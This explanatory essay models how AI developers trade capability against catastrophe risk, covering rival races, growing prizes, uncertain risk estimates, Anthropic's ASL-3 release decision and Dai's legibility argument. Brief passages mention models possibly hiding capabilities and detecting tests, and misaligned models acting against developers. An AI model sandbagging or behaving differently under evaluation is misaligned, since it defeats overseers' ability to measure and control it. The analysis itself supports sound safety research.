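The second case is hard to dismiss, since Gan cites surveys in which the median AI researcher puts the risk at 5 to 10%. Gan argues that the chance of catastrophe during a full-speed takeoff should be higher than these general estimates, and uses 25% as a cautious alternative. The common rule then lowers the risk from 25% to 3.8%, a reduction of 21 percentage points instead of 69.

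The companies can still race even if the 50% share doesn't fit. When the risk is below 11.8%, they would put more than half of their computing power into capability research even without a prize for finishing first. When takeoff is short and the reward for finishing early keeps its original strength, they put in 95%, the most the model allows.

Several simplifications in the model probably make the race look fiercer than it would be. Companies choose one research share for the whole period, so they can't respond to each other's progress as they do in the threshold model. They also lose nothing by turning customers away, whereas a real company needs revenue to pay for its computing power. The common rule serves the companies' combined interests and leaves out the harm that a catastrophe or a delay of more than four years would do to everyone else.

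## How the size of the prize changes the risk a developer accepts

The companies in Gan's model compete for a prize of fixed size. In reality the prize may grow, for instance if AI becomes able to cure more diseases or do more paid work. A larger prize can justify a larger risk, even for a developer without rivals.

### The break-even risk

Suppose a developer must either release a system now or abstain for good. A catastrophe is worth 0 to the developer, abstaining is worth B and a safe release is worth W. If the chance of catastrophe is p, releasing the system is worth (1 − p) × W on average. The developer gains by releasing it when this is more than B, so the highest risk it will accept is

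1 − B/W

If success is worth 1.25 times as much as abstaining, the developer accepts a risk of up to 20%. This limit rises to 50% if success is worth twice as much, and to 90% if it is worth ten times as much. A developer that always keeps to a 5% limit acts as if success were worth only about 1.05 times as much as abstaining.

B falls if the developer expects a rival to build the system anyway. Suppose W is 2 and B is 1, so the developer accepts a risk of up to 50%. It then learns that if it abstains, a rival will release a similar system with a 40% chance of catastrophe. Even if the rival's success would leave the developer no worse off than before, B falls to 0.6, and the developer accepts a risk of up to 70%.

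This assumes that the developer's release would stop the rival from releasing. If the rival would go ahead regardless, its 40% risk would reduce W as well as B, and the developer would still accept only a 50% risk. The argument that somebody else will build the system therefore justifies extra risk only if building it first changes what the rival does or what the developer loses to the rival.

### A larger prize in the one-developer model

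A developer that can choose its level of capability usually stops well short of the break-even risk. In Trammell's model, each unit of capability is worth 1 to the developer. If each unit is worth *a* instead, the developer maximises

exp(−C/S) × (*a* × C + k)

The same calculation as before gives a best choice of

C = S − k/*a*

Quadrupling the prize therefore has the same effect on the developer's choice as quartering k, what the developer has to lose. The table shows the results when k is 1.

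| Value of a unit of capability (*a*) | Capability at S = 2 | Survival at S = 2 | Capability at S = 4 | Survival at S = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 100% | 2 | 61% |
| 1 | 1 | 61% | 3 | 47% |
| 4 | 1.75 | 42% | 3.75 | 39% |
| 16 | 1.94 | 38% | 3.94 | 37% |

With S at 2, raising *a* from 1 to 4 lowers survival from 61% to 42%, although the technology is no more dangerous than before. When *a* is 4, success is worth eight times as much as abstaining, so the developer would accept a risk of up to 87.5% if its only alternative were to abstain. It chooses a risk of 58% because the lower chance of survival would outweigh the benefit of any further capability.

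The size of the prize changes the risk a developer accepts only if the developer is choosing less capability than it could reach. In the earlier example with a capability ceiling of 3 and S at 8, the chance of survival stays at 69% whether *a* is 1 or 100.

### Why extra wealth justifies only so much risk

The formula allows W to be any multiple of B, but people may not value wealth that way. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the economist Charles Jones asks how large a risk of human extinction a planner should accept for faster economic growth. The planner wants to maximise the total wellbeing of everyone alive, now and in future, giving later years somewhat less weight. Jones's cut-off is the break-even formula, where B is total wellbeing without advanced AI and W is total wellbeing with it.

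The answer depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which Jones represents with a number, γ. When γ is 1, wellbeing rises with the logarithm of consumption, so every doubling of consumption adds the same amount and there is no upper limit. When γ is 2, wellbeing is

ū − 1/consumption

Each doubling then adds half as much as the one before, and wellbeing can never exceed ū. Jones chooses ū so that a year of life is worth six times a year's consumption, which roughly matches the American figures of $250,000 and $40,000. If today's consumption counts as 1, ū is 7 and today's wellbeing is 6. Even infinite wealth would raise wellbeing by only a sixth, which would justify a risk of at most 14%. Ordinary growth without AI would provide roughly half of that gain, once later years are discounted, so Jones's cut-off for infinite wealth is 7.1%.

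The next table gives his main results. Without AI, consumption grows at 2% a year and 1% of people die each year.

| Value of γ | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth and half the death rate | Infinite consumption and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 93.4% | 57.2% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29.0% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | 26.9% |

When γ is 2 or 3, a planner who would reject a 10% risk for fast growth would also reject it for infinite wealth. The highest acceptable risk also falls as people get richer. If consumption were already twice today's level and γ were 2, infinite wealth would justify a risk of at most 7%, even if the alternative were no growth at all. Jones points out that poor people therefore have more reason to gamble on AI than rich people. A society that had already gained a lot from AI would have less reason to gamble again.

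#### Longer lives

In Jones's model, with γ at 2 and 10% growth, halving the death rate raises the cut-off for acceptable risk from 4.9% to 29%. The cut-off rises because extra years of life don't lose value the way extra consumption does, so a person's second century can be as good as the first.

Giving more weight to the future can make the planner more or less cautious, depending on whether AI extends lifespans. With infinite consumption and γ at 2, it lowers the cut-off for acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1% if lifespans stay the same, but raises it from 30.4% to 91.2% if AI halves the death rate, because future generations would live longer too. Jones cautions that the model treats a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population. Many people think extinction is worse, and including that view in the model would lower the acceptable risk.

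#### Safer growth

Jones also considers a planner who chooses how long to use an AI that raises consumption by 10% a year and carries a constant yearly risk of extinction. He gives results for yearly risks of 2% and 1%. The lower rows of this table show what his formula gives for safer AI.

| Yearly risk | Total risk accepted, γ = 1 | Total risk accepted, γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0% | 0% |
| 1% | 33% | 4.4% |
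| 0.5% | 50% | 5.3% |
| 0.25% | 57% | 4.3% |
| 0.1% | 61% | 2.6% |

At a yearly risk of 2%, the planner never uses the AI, so the total risk is zero. Halving the yearly risk makes the AI worth using, and the total risk rises to 33% with γ at 1, or 4.4% with γ at 2. The case with γ at 1 is Trammell's model with k at 6, and further safety progress pushes the total risk towards 63%. With γ at 2, the total risk never gets much above 5% and then falls, because the planner soon has little use for more growth. Diminishing returns to wealth therefore limit the harm that safety progress can do in this model, and eventually make that progress beneficial.

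### Bostrom on when to launch superintelligence

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, concentrates on longer lives. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds human abilities. He counts only the interests of people who are already alive, and assumes that they have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence could keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, they would live about 1,400 more years. Launching it would then raise their life expectancy as long as the risk of killing everyone was below

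1 − 40/1,400 = 97.1%

If superintelligence added only 20 years of life, the highest acceptable risk would be 33.3%. Bostrom compares launching it to risky surgery for a disease that would otherwise be fatal.

A patient might wait for a safer operation, and Bostrom's next model allows a delay. Safety work lowers the risk of catastrophe by a fixed percentage each year, but 2.5% of people die each year in the meantime. His solution for the best launch date implies that

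risk at launch = (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r)

where m₀ is the yearly death rate before superintelligence, m₁ is the death rate after it, and r is the rate at which safety work reduces the risk. The starting risk isn't in the formula. It affects how long people should wait, but not how much risk they should accept at the end of the wait.

| Starting risk | Yearly cut in the risk | Best delay | Risk at launch |
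|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 9.4 years | 18.6% |
| 25% | 10% | 2.8 years | 18.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 3.9 years | 3.4% |

Even a planner who has no risk target and only wants to maximise life expectancy responds to a breakthrough that halves the starting risk by launching 6.6 years sooner, which leaves the risk at launch unchanged. If safety progress is faster, so that the risk falls by 50% a year instead of 10%, the launch comes 5.5 years sooner and is also much safer, because each month of waiting achieves more. When the starting risk is already below the level in the formula, the best choice is to launch immediately, and any reduction in the starting risk makes the launch safer.

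A larger prize raises the accepted risk here too, but only up to a point. When safety work cuts the risk by 10% a year, the planner launches at a risk of 6.4% if success would extend remaining life expectancy to 60 years, 18.6% if it would extend it to 1,400 years, and 19.2% if people would never die. Bostrom finds a similar limit for quality of life. Once the future is attractive enough, the main concern is living to reach it, and making it 10,000 times better than the present hardly changes the best launch date.

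Bostrom also expects safety research to advance fastest just after AGI exists, when researchers can study the actual system. For many settings, the best plan is to develop AGI quickly and then pause for months or a few years before releasing it fully. He doesn't recommend a particular policy, and lists ways a badly designed pause could backfire, such as driving development into secret or military programmes.

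#### Objections

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström objects that Bostrom leaves out future generations and considers people's wellbeing but mostly ignores what they want. He expects that most people would reject the whole idea if asked what risk of dying in an AI catastrophe they would accept for a chance to live to 1,000. He argues that nobody should take such a gamble without the consent of a solid majority of the world's population.

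In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a commenter argued that, by the same reasoning, earlier generations should have risked everything for a slim chance of immortality. Bostrom replied that he doesn't necessarily endorse the perspective he analysed, but that it could be one part of a more plausible view. He also argued that governments already spend far more on people alive today than on distant generations.

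Leaving future generations out of the calculation matters most when delay is an option. If only people now alive count, each year of delay means 2.5% of them miss the benefits, but if everyone who might ever live counts, a few decades of delay matter very little compared with extinction. Bostrom argued in 2003 that, on the second view, even very long delays could be worthwhile if they made extinction less likely.

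### Private and social stakes

Jones and Bostrom ask what would be best for large groups of people, but a company may consider only its own gains and losses. Suppose a company would be worth $200 billion if it held a system back and $1 trillion if it released it safely. If the company cared only about its expected value, it would accept a risk of up to 80%. Jones's planner, with γ at 2 and no gain in lifespan, would accept at most 4.9% for 10% growth. The company could lose at most its $200 billion, while a catastrophe would cost the public far more.

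Companies in financial trouble have even less to lose. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) observes that many frontier developers are startups with enormous losses that are using up their cash quickly. A company that expects to fail without a breakthrough has a B close to zero, so it would accept almost any risk to get one. The paper proposes mandatory catastrophe insurance. Insurers would require minimum safety measures, which would raise standards at the least careful companies.

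A company that counted its own losses in full would still take too much risk, because it would ignore the losses of others. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, a catastrophe ruins both players, but the winner, which deploys first, considers only its own loss. Suppose development costs 1, success is worth 3 to the winner and nothing to the other player, and each player loses 10 in a catastrophe. The winner would accept a risk of up to 15%. Someone who counted both players' losses would accept only 9%, and the gap would be wider if the catastrophe also harmed people outside the industry.

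Part of the private prize is not a gain to society. In Gan's model, a company that moves faster is more likely to win a prize that one of the companies will win anyway.

Individuals may also accept more risk than humanity should. Binder (2021) found in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* that a risk of a few per cent could easily be a rational gamble for humanity, but that selfish people who value their own survival should accept more. He concluded that spreading safety techniques might not always reduce the risk of extinction.

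Companies can also undervalue success, because customers and patients receive benefits that a company can't charge for. If AI would halve the death rate, Jones's planner would accept a risk of 29%, far more than a company with a 5% limit would. A company has an incentive to take too much risk when success, compared with abstaining, is worth more to it than to the public. This is likely when most of the prize is commercial and most of the damage would fall on outsiders. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that companies have less reason to invest in safety when harms are delayed, spread over many people or hard to trace. A sudden catastrophe might be easy to trace, but it might leave nobody to hold the company responsible.

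### A fixed target when the prize grows

The prize is likely to grow as AI becomes more capable, at the same time as researchers make AI safer. Suppose Trammell's developer starts with S at 2 and *a* at 1, and accepts a 39% risk. If only safety improves and S doubles, the risk rises to 53%. If only the prize grows and *a* quadruples, it rises to 58%. If both happen, it rises to 61%. An observer might blame safety research for the whole increase, even though the larger prize alone would have raised the risk to 58%.

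A developer with a true 5% target would ignore the size of the prize, but would give up more expected benefit by keeping to the target as the prize grew. At S = 4 and k = 1, a developer that obeys the limit gives up about 0.7 units of expected benefit when *a* is 1, and about 4.5 units when *a* is 4. A company that can rewrite its own limit therefore has the strongest reason to do so when success would bring the largest benefit, though a limit that somebody else enforces is harder to relax.

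A change in the prize can also lower the risk a developer accepts. If extra wealth matters much less to people as they get richer, those who have already benefited from AI have less to gain from the next system. Medical advances that don't depend on superintelligence would give people more to lose and more time to wait.

Accepted risk could therefore stay constant without a fixed target, if the effects of safer technology and a changing prize happened to cancel out.

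## Measuring risk better, compared with reducing it

The developers in most of the earlier examples knew how dangerous their systems were. In practice, nobody can observe a 5% chance of catastrophe. A company estimates the risk from tests and expert judgement, so its limit applies to the estimate. A more precise estimate may change how the company behaves even though the system is as dangerous as before.

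### Two rules for an uncertain estimate

Suppose a company's estimates are right on average, with a standard error of 2 percentage points, so that about two-thirds of them fall within 2 points of the true risk. Under a point-estimate rule, the company releases a system if the estimated risk is below 5%. Under a safety-margin rule, it releases a system only if

estimate + 1.645 × standard error ≤ 5%

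With this margin, a system whose true risk is exactly 5% passes only one time in 20. When the standard error is 2 points, the highest estimate that passes is 1.7%. If better tests halve the error to 1 point, that limit rises to 3.4%.

The table shows what happens if half of the company's candidate systems have a true risk of 3% and the other half have a true risk of 7%. The last column gives the average risk across all candidates, with zero risk for any system the company holds back.

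| Rule | Standard error | 3% systems released | 7% systems released | Average risk per candidate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point estimate | 2 points | 84% | 16% | 1.8% |
| Point estimate | 1 point | 98% | 2% | 1.5% |
| Safety margin | 2 points | 26% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Safety margin | 1 point | 64% | 0.01% | 1.0% |

Under the point-estimate rule, measurement noise causes the company to release some dangerous systems and hold back some acceptable ones. Better measurement corrects both mistakes. The company stops the systems with a 7% risk, but it also releases more systems with a 3% risk, which cancels 43% of the benefit.

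Under the safety-margin rule, the company hardly ever released a 7% system, so better tests prevent almost no such releases. They mainly let the company release more 3% systems, which adds about 40 times as much risk as the tests remove. The company still runs less risk than it would under the point-estimate rule, and the public gets more than twice as many systems that meet the limit.

Reducing the danger has a different result from measuring it better. A system with an estimated risk of 3% and an error of 2 points fails the safety-margin rule. If safety research halves the danger, the estimate falls to 1.5% and the system passes. If better tests halve the error instead, the estimate stays at 3% and the system also passes. The company releases the system in both cases, but the public faces twice as much risk when only the error has been reduced.

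The same difference appears if the company raises capability until it reaches its limit. Under the safety-margin rule, its average risk doubles from 1.7% to 3.4% with better tests. With a safety technique that left the error unchanged, it would build a more capable system and its average risk would stay at 1.7%. Under the point-estimate rule, the company runs a 5% risk on average in either case, if its overestimates and underestimates balance out.

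### Why the most optimistic estimate goes first

Estimates that are right on average can still be too low for the systems that companies release. Suppose five companies could each build a system with a true risk of 7%, and each estimates the risk independently with a typical error of 2 percentage points. Each company has a 16% chance of estimating the risk below 5%, but there is a 58% chance that at least one will. The lowest of the five estimates is 4.7% on average. The company that releases first has probably made the largest underestimate, much as the winner of an auction has often overestimated the item's value.

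Better measurement is especially useful here. Halving the error cuts the chance that somebody releases the system from 58% to 11%. If every company used a safety margin, the chance would be 2% even with the larger error. The companies could also pool their estimates and all follow the average, which would cut the chance to about 1%. But pooling works only if their errors are independent, which they won't be if all five companies rely on the same flawed test.

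One commenter on Trammell's post used a similar argument to defend much of today's technical safety work, arguing that it helps developers form a shared understanding of the danger, which makes an unusually optimistic developer less likely to press ahead alone. Trammell welcomed the point and replied that worries about risk compensation could be a reason to keep safety work focused on building that shared understanding.

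Selection also happens inside a company. If a company tests five versions of a system and releases the one that looks safest, its risk estimate for that version will tend to be too low. It can reverse this bias by relying on the worst result. Before releasing Claude Opus 4, Anthropic tested several snapshots, which are copies of a model saved at different points in training, and gave its decision-makers the most concerning scores from any of them.

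### Claude Opus 4 and the decision of May 2025

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 under stronger safeguards, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), without having established that the model needed them. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the relevant threshold is the ability to significantly help people with basic scientific training to obtain, make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic's policy also required the safeguards if the company had not yet determined that a model was far enough below the threshold. This condition works like a safety margin, because uncertainty alone can trigger it.

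In one of the tests, groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to plan how to acquire a biological weapon. People with ordinary internet access scored 25% on average, and people who also had Claude Opus 4 without its safeguards scored 63%, higher by a factor of 2.53. Anthropic considered a factor of up to 2.8 acceptable and a factor of 5 or more a significant additional risk.

A rule that used only the point estimate would have cleared the model in this trial, but the groups were small and scores varied widely. Each group had nine people. If the 13-point margins Anthropic reports are the spread between participants, the standard error of the 2.53 estimate is roughly 0.5. Adding 1.645 standard errors gives 3.3, which is above the acceptable level. If the margins are already the standard error of each group's average, the same calculation gives 4.9.

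Other tests gave mixed results. On one of two long virology tasks, the model scored 0.83, above the 0.80 threshold that Anthropic took as a sign that a model needed ASL-3. But it beat experts on only 17 of 33 questions about biological weapons, far short of the 27 that would have caused concern. Anthropic concluded that it could not rule out the need for ASL-3 safeguards. Claude Sonnet 4, which multiplied scores in the planning trial by only 1.70, stayed at the lower level.

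Anthropic responded to the uncertainty by strengthening its safeguards, including filters that block certain answers about biological weapons, instead of delaying the release further. It had started preparing these safeguards after its previous model, and that earlier work let it be careful without giving up the release.

Anthropic also said it might remove or adjust the protections if further testing showed the model was below the threshold. Under a policy like this, reassuring evidence can lead to weaker safeguards on a model that has not changed.

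Some reassuring evidence came nine months later. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 novices eight weeks in a real laboratory to attempt tasks that resemble the steps for producing a virus. About half could use leading AI models, including Claude Opus 4, without the companies' safety filters, and the rest had only the internet. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% in the internet-only group. Pooling all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

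The top of that interval is below Anthropic's acceptable level of 2.8, but one trial scored written plans and the other scored laboratory work, so the two figures measure different things. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case. They had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to finish the core tasks, but so few people in either group succeeded that the trial could easily have missed a real effect.

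By then, companies had already replaced the models the result described. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 treats that model as capable of helping to make known chemical and biological weapons, and the company kept its expanded biological safeguards. Anthropic had observed in 2025 that models take longer to judge as they get closer to a threshold. If so, a developer with a safety-margin rule becomes more cautious as its models improve, unless its tests improve too.

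#### Narrower margins and wider access

A safety margin can also apply to individual requests. A filter that can't reliably tell dangerous questions from harmless ones has to block many harmless ones to catch the dangerous ones. For Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic chose a "temporarily wider safety margin" against attempts to get around its cybersecurity safeguards while it worked on reducing false alarms. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reports that the company narrowed such a margin by cutting the number of biology requests it blocked on Claude Fable 5 by about 85%, while still barring work with both peaceful and harmful uses, such as virology and toxicology.

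If every block that Anthropic removed was a false alarm, users gained access without any loss of safety. Better detection is therefore more useful than a better estimate of a model's overall risk, because it can help the company tell harmless uses from harmful ones and allow only the harmless ones. Any dangerous request that now gets through would offset part of this benefit.

Uncertainty doesn't always make a company more cautious. In 2026 Anthropic raised its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models (those that act against their developers' intentions) from very low to low. It attributed the change to greater uncertainty after incidents during cybersecurity tests, but still released Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. The assessed risk was evidently still below the level at which the company would have withheld them.

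### Problems missing from the estimate

A margin of 1.645 standard errors covers only the errors that a company knows how to calculate. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists two others among its limitations: models may have stronger hidden capabilities, and may detect tests more often, than the company believes. Running the same tests again would reduce the calculated error without correcting either problem. Some evidence has no standard error. MCNAIR reviewed the public evidence on whether Claude Mythos 5.1 could help a skilled team build a new kind of biological or chemical weapon. It found that Anthropic's reassuring conclusion depended mostly on what human testers had failed to get from the model.

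In November 2025 the researcher Wei Dai made a broader argument about dangers that decision-makers overlook. Dai calls a safety problem legible if company leaders and policymakers can understand it, and they are unlikely to deploy an AI system until such a problem appears solved. An illegible problem is obscure or easy to miss, so they may deploy the system without solving it. Many of Dai's examples are philosophical, such as whether AI systems will be competent at philosophy.

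Dai concludes that work on highly legible problems has low or even negative value, because solving them brings deployment forward and leaves less time for the illegible ones. Suppose leaders won't deploy until a legible problem is solved, which will take ten years. An illegible problem would carry a 30% risk of catastrophe if they deployed today, and other researchers reduce that risk by a tenth each year.

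- If nobody speeds up work on the legible problem, leaders deploy after ten years at a risk of 10%.
- If extra research solves it in six years, they deploy at a risk of 16%.
- If somebody instead makes the illegible problem legible, and leaders insist on a risk of at most 5%, they wait 17 years.

The third case shows why Dai thinks making a problem legible is almost as good as solving it. Dai ranks it above working directly on illegible problems, because companies are unlikely to adopt a solution to a problem they don't recognise. Research on a problem can therefore become harmful once leaders understand it, if other problems remain hidden. Researchers should then move on, although their careers and institutions may push them to continue.

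#### Will leaders wait?

The argument depends on leaders holding back until legible problems are solved, which one commenter called the "halt assumption". The commenter doubted it, citing the $200 million contract with xAI that the Pentagon announced about a week after the company's Grok model called itself "MechaHitler". Another commenter thought competition would push companies to deploy a system even if somebody clearly showed them a 20% chance of catastrophe.

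If these commenters are right, the example changes. Suppose leaders will deploy in six years whatever happens, and the legible problem adds an independent 20% risk if it is still unsolved. Solving it in time then cuts the total risk from 33% to 16%, and the public gets the full benefit because the leaders don't deploy any sooner in response.

The doubt also applies to Dai's remedy, because if leaders ignore the problems they already understand, explaining another one may not slow them down. One critic argued that companies nearly always follow the profit motive, and that a leader who wanted to slow down would face pressure from investors or lose to competitors. Another participant replied that the heads of the leading companies would still accept a ready-made solution to the danger of losing control of AI, since such a disaster would kill them too. That makes legible solutions look valuable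 again, because leaders might adopt them even if they wouldn't wait for them.

#### Which problems matter most?

Other replies accept that leaders might wait, but question whether hidden problems matter so much. One commenter thought that obscure problems would tend to matter less, because if researchers have discussed a problem for years without finding a clear route from it to catastrophe, there may not be one. Their failure to find a route is some evidence, but it is weaker when few people have studied the problem, and Dai points out that problems illegible to leaders are often illegible to researchers and funders too.

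Work on legible problems can also help researchers solve less legible ones. According to Dai, Paul Christiano thinks researchers may need to align current models before they can align much more capable ones, so work on RLHF could build skills for a less legible task. Suppose that, in the example, the early solution to the legible problem also doubled the yearly reduction in the illegible risk to 20%. Leaders would then deploy after six years at a risk of about 8%, lower than the 10% they would have accepted after ten years. Dai would respond by asking whether there are even less legible problems that would be safer to work on.

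A more pessimistic commenter worried less about false confidence than about harmful side effects, and argued that progress on legible problems often makes illegible ones worse, with RLHF as the main example. If so, safety work could backfire even without changing the deployment date.

In discussing these replies, Dai suggested that decision-makers could learn that problems they don't understand probably exist, and stop treating solutions to the visible ones as sufficient. Nobody would then have to explain each hidden problem to them separately. Under the safety-margin rule, this would mean adding an allowance for unknown dangers that doesn't shrink when tests become more precise. But nobody knows how large this allowance should be, and a very large one would stop all development.

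### Learning how close rivals are

Tests of a company's models can also tell its competitors how far ahead or behind they are. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, study how such information affects two states that race to build a dangerous technology. They extend the model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, in which precautions slow a team down and the highest score always wins. Here, a higher score only improves the odds:

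chance of winning = 1/(1 + exp(−m × lead))

The number m measures how decisive the race is. A lead of 0.2 gives a 60% chance of winning if m is 2, 77% if it is 6 and 98% if it is 20. More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because cutting back on safety is more likely to secure a win.

The researchers compare states that know neither side's capability, only their own, or both. When a state learns its own capability, the race never becomes safer on average. A state that doesn't know whether it is ahead or behind can't tell whether cutting corners would help it, so it is reluctant to cut them.

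Learning a rival's capability can lower or raise the risk of disaster, depending on how close the rival is. This is easiest to see when the better performer is certain to win. Suppose capabilities are spread evenly from zero upwards, enmity is 0.9, and a state has a capability of 0.95. If it knows only its own capability, it chooses a safety level of 0.5, and its system has a 50% chance of causing a disaster. If it learns that its rival is far behind, at 0.05, it can take every precaution, and the risk falls to zero. If it learns that the rival is close, at 0.85, it cuts its safety level to 0.11, and the risk rises to 89%.

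Which effect is stronger depends on decisiveness (m). In the researchers' main numerical example, public information is safer than private information when m is below 6 and more dangerous when it is above 6. At low decisiveness, two close rivals gain little by cutting corners, so discovering that they are close does less harm.

Historical cases illustrate both effects. In the late 1950s the United States wrongly believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and hurried to build its own. By 1961 the United States had 40 and the Soviet Union had four. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that accurate information might have prevented that race. Accurate information had the opposite effect in 1957, when the United States learned from the launch of Sputnik that a rival it had underestimated was slightly ahead, and gave its own delayed satellite programme new priority.

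Better knowledge of the technology can also make a race more decisive. Early estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons. As scientists narrowed the range, governments became more confident that additional effort would produce a weapon, and American spending rose sharply. These cases illustrate the model but don't test it, because the researchers had no direct measure of decisiveness and many other things also changed.

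When an AI company publishes the results of a dangerous-capability test, rivals learn how strong the model is as well as how dangerous. Since the leading companies have been fairly close in capability, rivals are more likely to learn that the race is close than that they are too far behind to win. This could increase risk if a small lead decides who wins. Companies could reduce the problem by giving the detailed results to an outside evaluator instead of publishing them.

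However, the states in this model choose their precautions only once, so they can't respond to each other as the companies do in Fudenberg and Koh's pacing model. Emery-Xu and colleagues note that information may help when rivals can make agreements and adjust to each other's behaviour.

### When better measurement increases risk

Whether better measurement helps depends largely on what the developer would have done without it. Suppose a system is equally likely to carry a 1% or a 9% risk, for an average of 5%. A developer that accepts an average risk of up to 6% would release it untested, while one that accepts only 4% would hold it back. If a perfect test revealed the true risk, both would release the system only if that risk was 1%.

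The same test lowers the first developer's average risk from 5% to 0.5% and raises the second developer's from zero to 0.5%. The test may still be worthwhile in the second case, because it gives the public an even chance of getting a useful system that is quite safe.

The result is worse if the test misses something. Suppose both versions also carry a 10% risk from a problem nobody has noticed. The first developer's total risk still falls, from about 15% to 5%, because it releases the system half as often and avoids the worse version. The second developer's risk rises from zero to 5%, ten times the risk it believes it is accepting. A partial test is therefore most dangerous when used by a developer that was cautious for good reasons it did not fully understand.

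Measuring risk makes developers that would otherwise go ahead safer by exposing dangerous systems, and the safer systems it clears offset only part of that gain. If developers are holding back because they are uncertain, a reassuring result removes their reason to wait, and the risk this adds can far exceed the risk that measurement removes. For both groups, a bad result can stop a release but gives nobody a reason to speed up, unless it also reveals that a rival is close.

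A company could keep its average risk from rising by tightening its limit as its tests improve. In the first example, when the error falls from 2 points to 1, lowering the limit from 5% to 3.4% would keep the highest accepted estimate at 1.7%. But the company would then release only 10% of its systems whose true risk is 3%, compared with 26% before the tests improved, so it would have little commercial reason to pay for the tests.

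## Risk per release and risk over the whole period

A company can keep every release within its limit and still run a much larger risk in total. If each release carries a 1% chance of catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe in *n* releases is

1 − 0.99^*n*

That comes to 18% for 20 releases and 33% for 40. A company that runs a 5% risk each time, as in the earlier examples, reaches 40% after ten releases.

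A company can therefore offset a safety gain by releasing more often as well as by building stronger models. Suppose it plans 20 releases over five years, each with a 1% risk, and a safety technique then halves the risk of any given model. If its plans don't change, the total risk falls from 18% to about 10%. If it makes each model more capable until the risk is back at 1%, the total returns to 18%. If it also doubles the number of releases, the total rises to 33%. The company has then offset about 270% of the safety gain while keeping every release within its 1% limit.

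### A fixed number of risky steps

The result is different if the releases are steps towards a particular capability. Suppose the company needs 20 advances to get there, and each carries a 1% risk however quickly they follow one another. The total risk is 18% whether the company takes ten years or five. Taking five years raises the yearly risk from 2% to 4% and brings any catastrophe forward. To lower the total, the company would have to make the steps safer or stop before the last one.

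*AI acceleration*, an article in the newsletter Faster, Please!, argues that taking ten steps in five years instead of 20 years reduces people's exposure to AI risks. The shorter period does reduce exposure to danger that builds up with time, but not to danger that comes from the steps themselves.

### State hazard and step hazard

State hazard comes from models that already exist, and it builds up for as long as they remain in use. Step hazard is the danger of moving to a stronger model whose properties nobody yet knows. Gan, who takes the distinction from Bostrom, combines them in one equation:

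hazard = [h(F) + k(F) × speed] × exp(−S)

- F is the capability of the most advanced model, which rises from 0 to 1 during the takeoff period.
- h(F) is the state hazard per month at that capability.
- k(F) is the step hazard per unit of capability gained. Multiplying it by speed, the capability gained per month, gives a monthly figure.
- S is the stock of safety knowledge. It reduces both hazards in the same proportion, and each addition of about 0.69 halves them.

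If the monthly hazards add up to H, the chance of catastrophe over the whole period is 1 − exp(−H). A hazard of 1% a month adds up to 0.12 over a year, which gives an 11% chance.

In the next table, existing models add 0.01 of hazard a month at every level of capability, and the steps add 0.24 over the whole route.

| Time taken | Step hazard only, no safety progress | Both hazards, no safety progress | Both hazards, safety research cuts them by 10% a month |
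|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 21% | 30% | 18% |
| 24 months | 21% | 38% | 16% |
| 48 months | 21% | 51% | 13% |

Without safety progress, a slower company takes the same steps as a faster one and spends longer exposed to dangerous models. The slower company is safer if safety improves enough, because it then takes most of its steps after the hazard has fallen.

### Holding the monthly risk constant

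Gan's equation also shows how fast a company can go if it keeps its hazard at a fixed monthly level, *c*:

speed = [*c* × exp(S) − h(F)]/k(F)

This company uses each gain in safety knowledge to move faster, so its risk stays the same from one month to the next, but its total risk over the whole period can still fall.

Without further safety progress, the company that needs 24 months has a hazard of 2% a month, half from existing models and half from steps. Suppose a breakthrough halves both. At the old pace, total risk would fall from 38% to 21%. If the company instead keeps its hazard at 2% a month, existing models account for only 0.5%, which leaves 1.5% for steps that are now half as dangerous. It can therefore go three times as fast and finish in eight months. Total risk falls to 15%, because the company faces the same monthly hazard for fewer months.

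This favourable result holds only if the danger ends when the finished system arrives, as Gan assumes for the takeoff period. If the finished system still posed a hazard of 0.5% a month, the risk by month 24 would be 21% at either pace. If stronger systems also had a higher state hazard, arriving early would be worse than arriving late.

Continued safety progress can also reverse the result. If research kept cutting the hazard by 10% a month after the breakthrough, total risk would be about 8% at the 24-month pace and 10% at the eight-month pace.

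### When a month of delay lowers risk

Gan gives a test for whether a short pause lowers total risk, assuming that the company afterwards resumes its old path at its old pace. The pause helps if

m × A > w

Here m is the safety knowledge gained per month of pause, A is the hazard still to come, and w is the monthly hazard from models that already exist. The left side is roughly the future hazard that a month of learning removes, and the right side is the exposure that the month adds.

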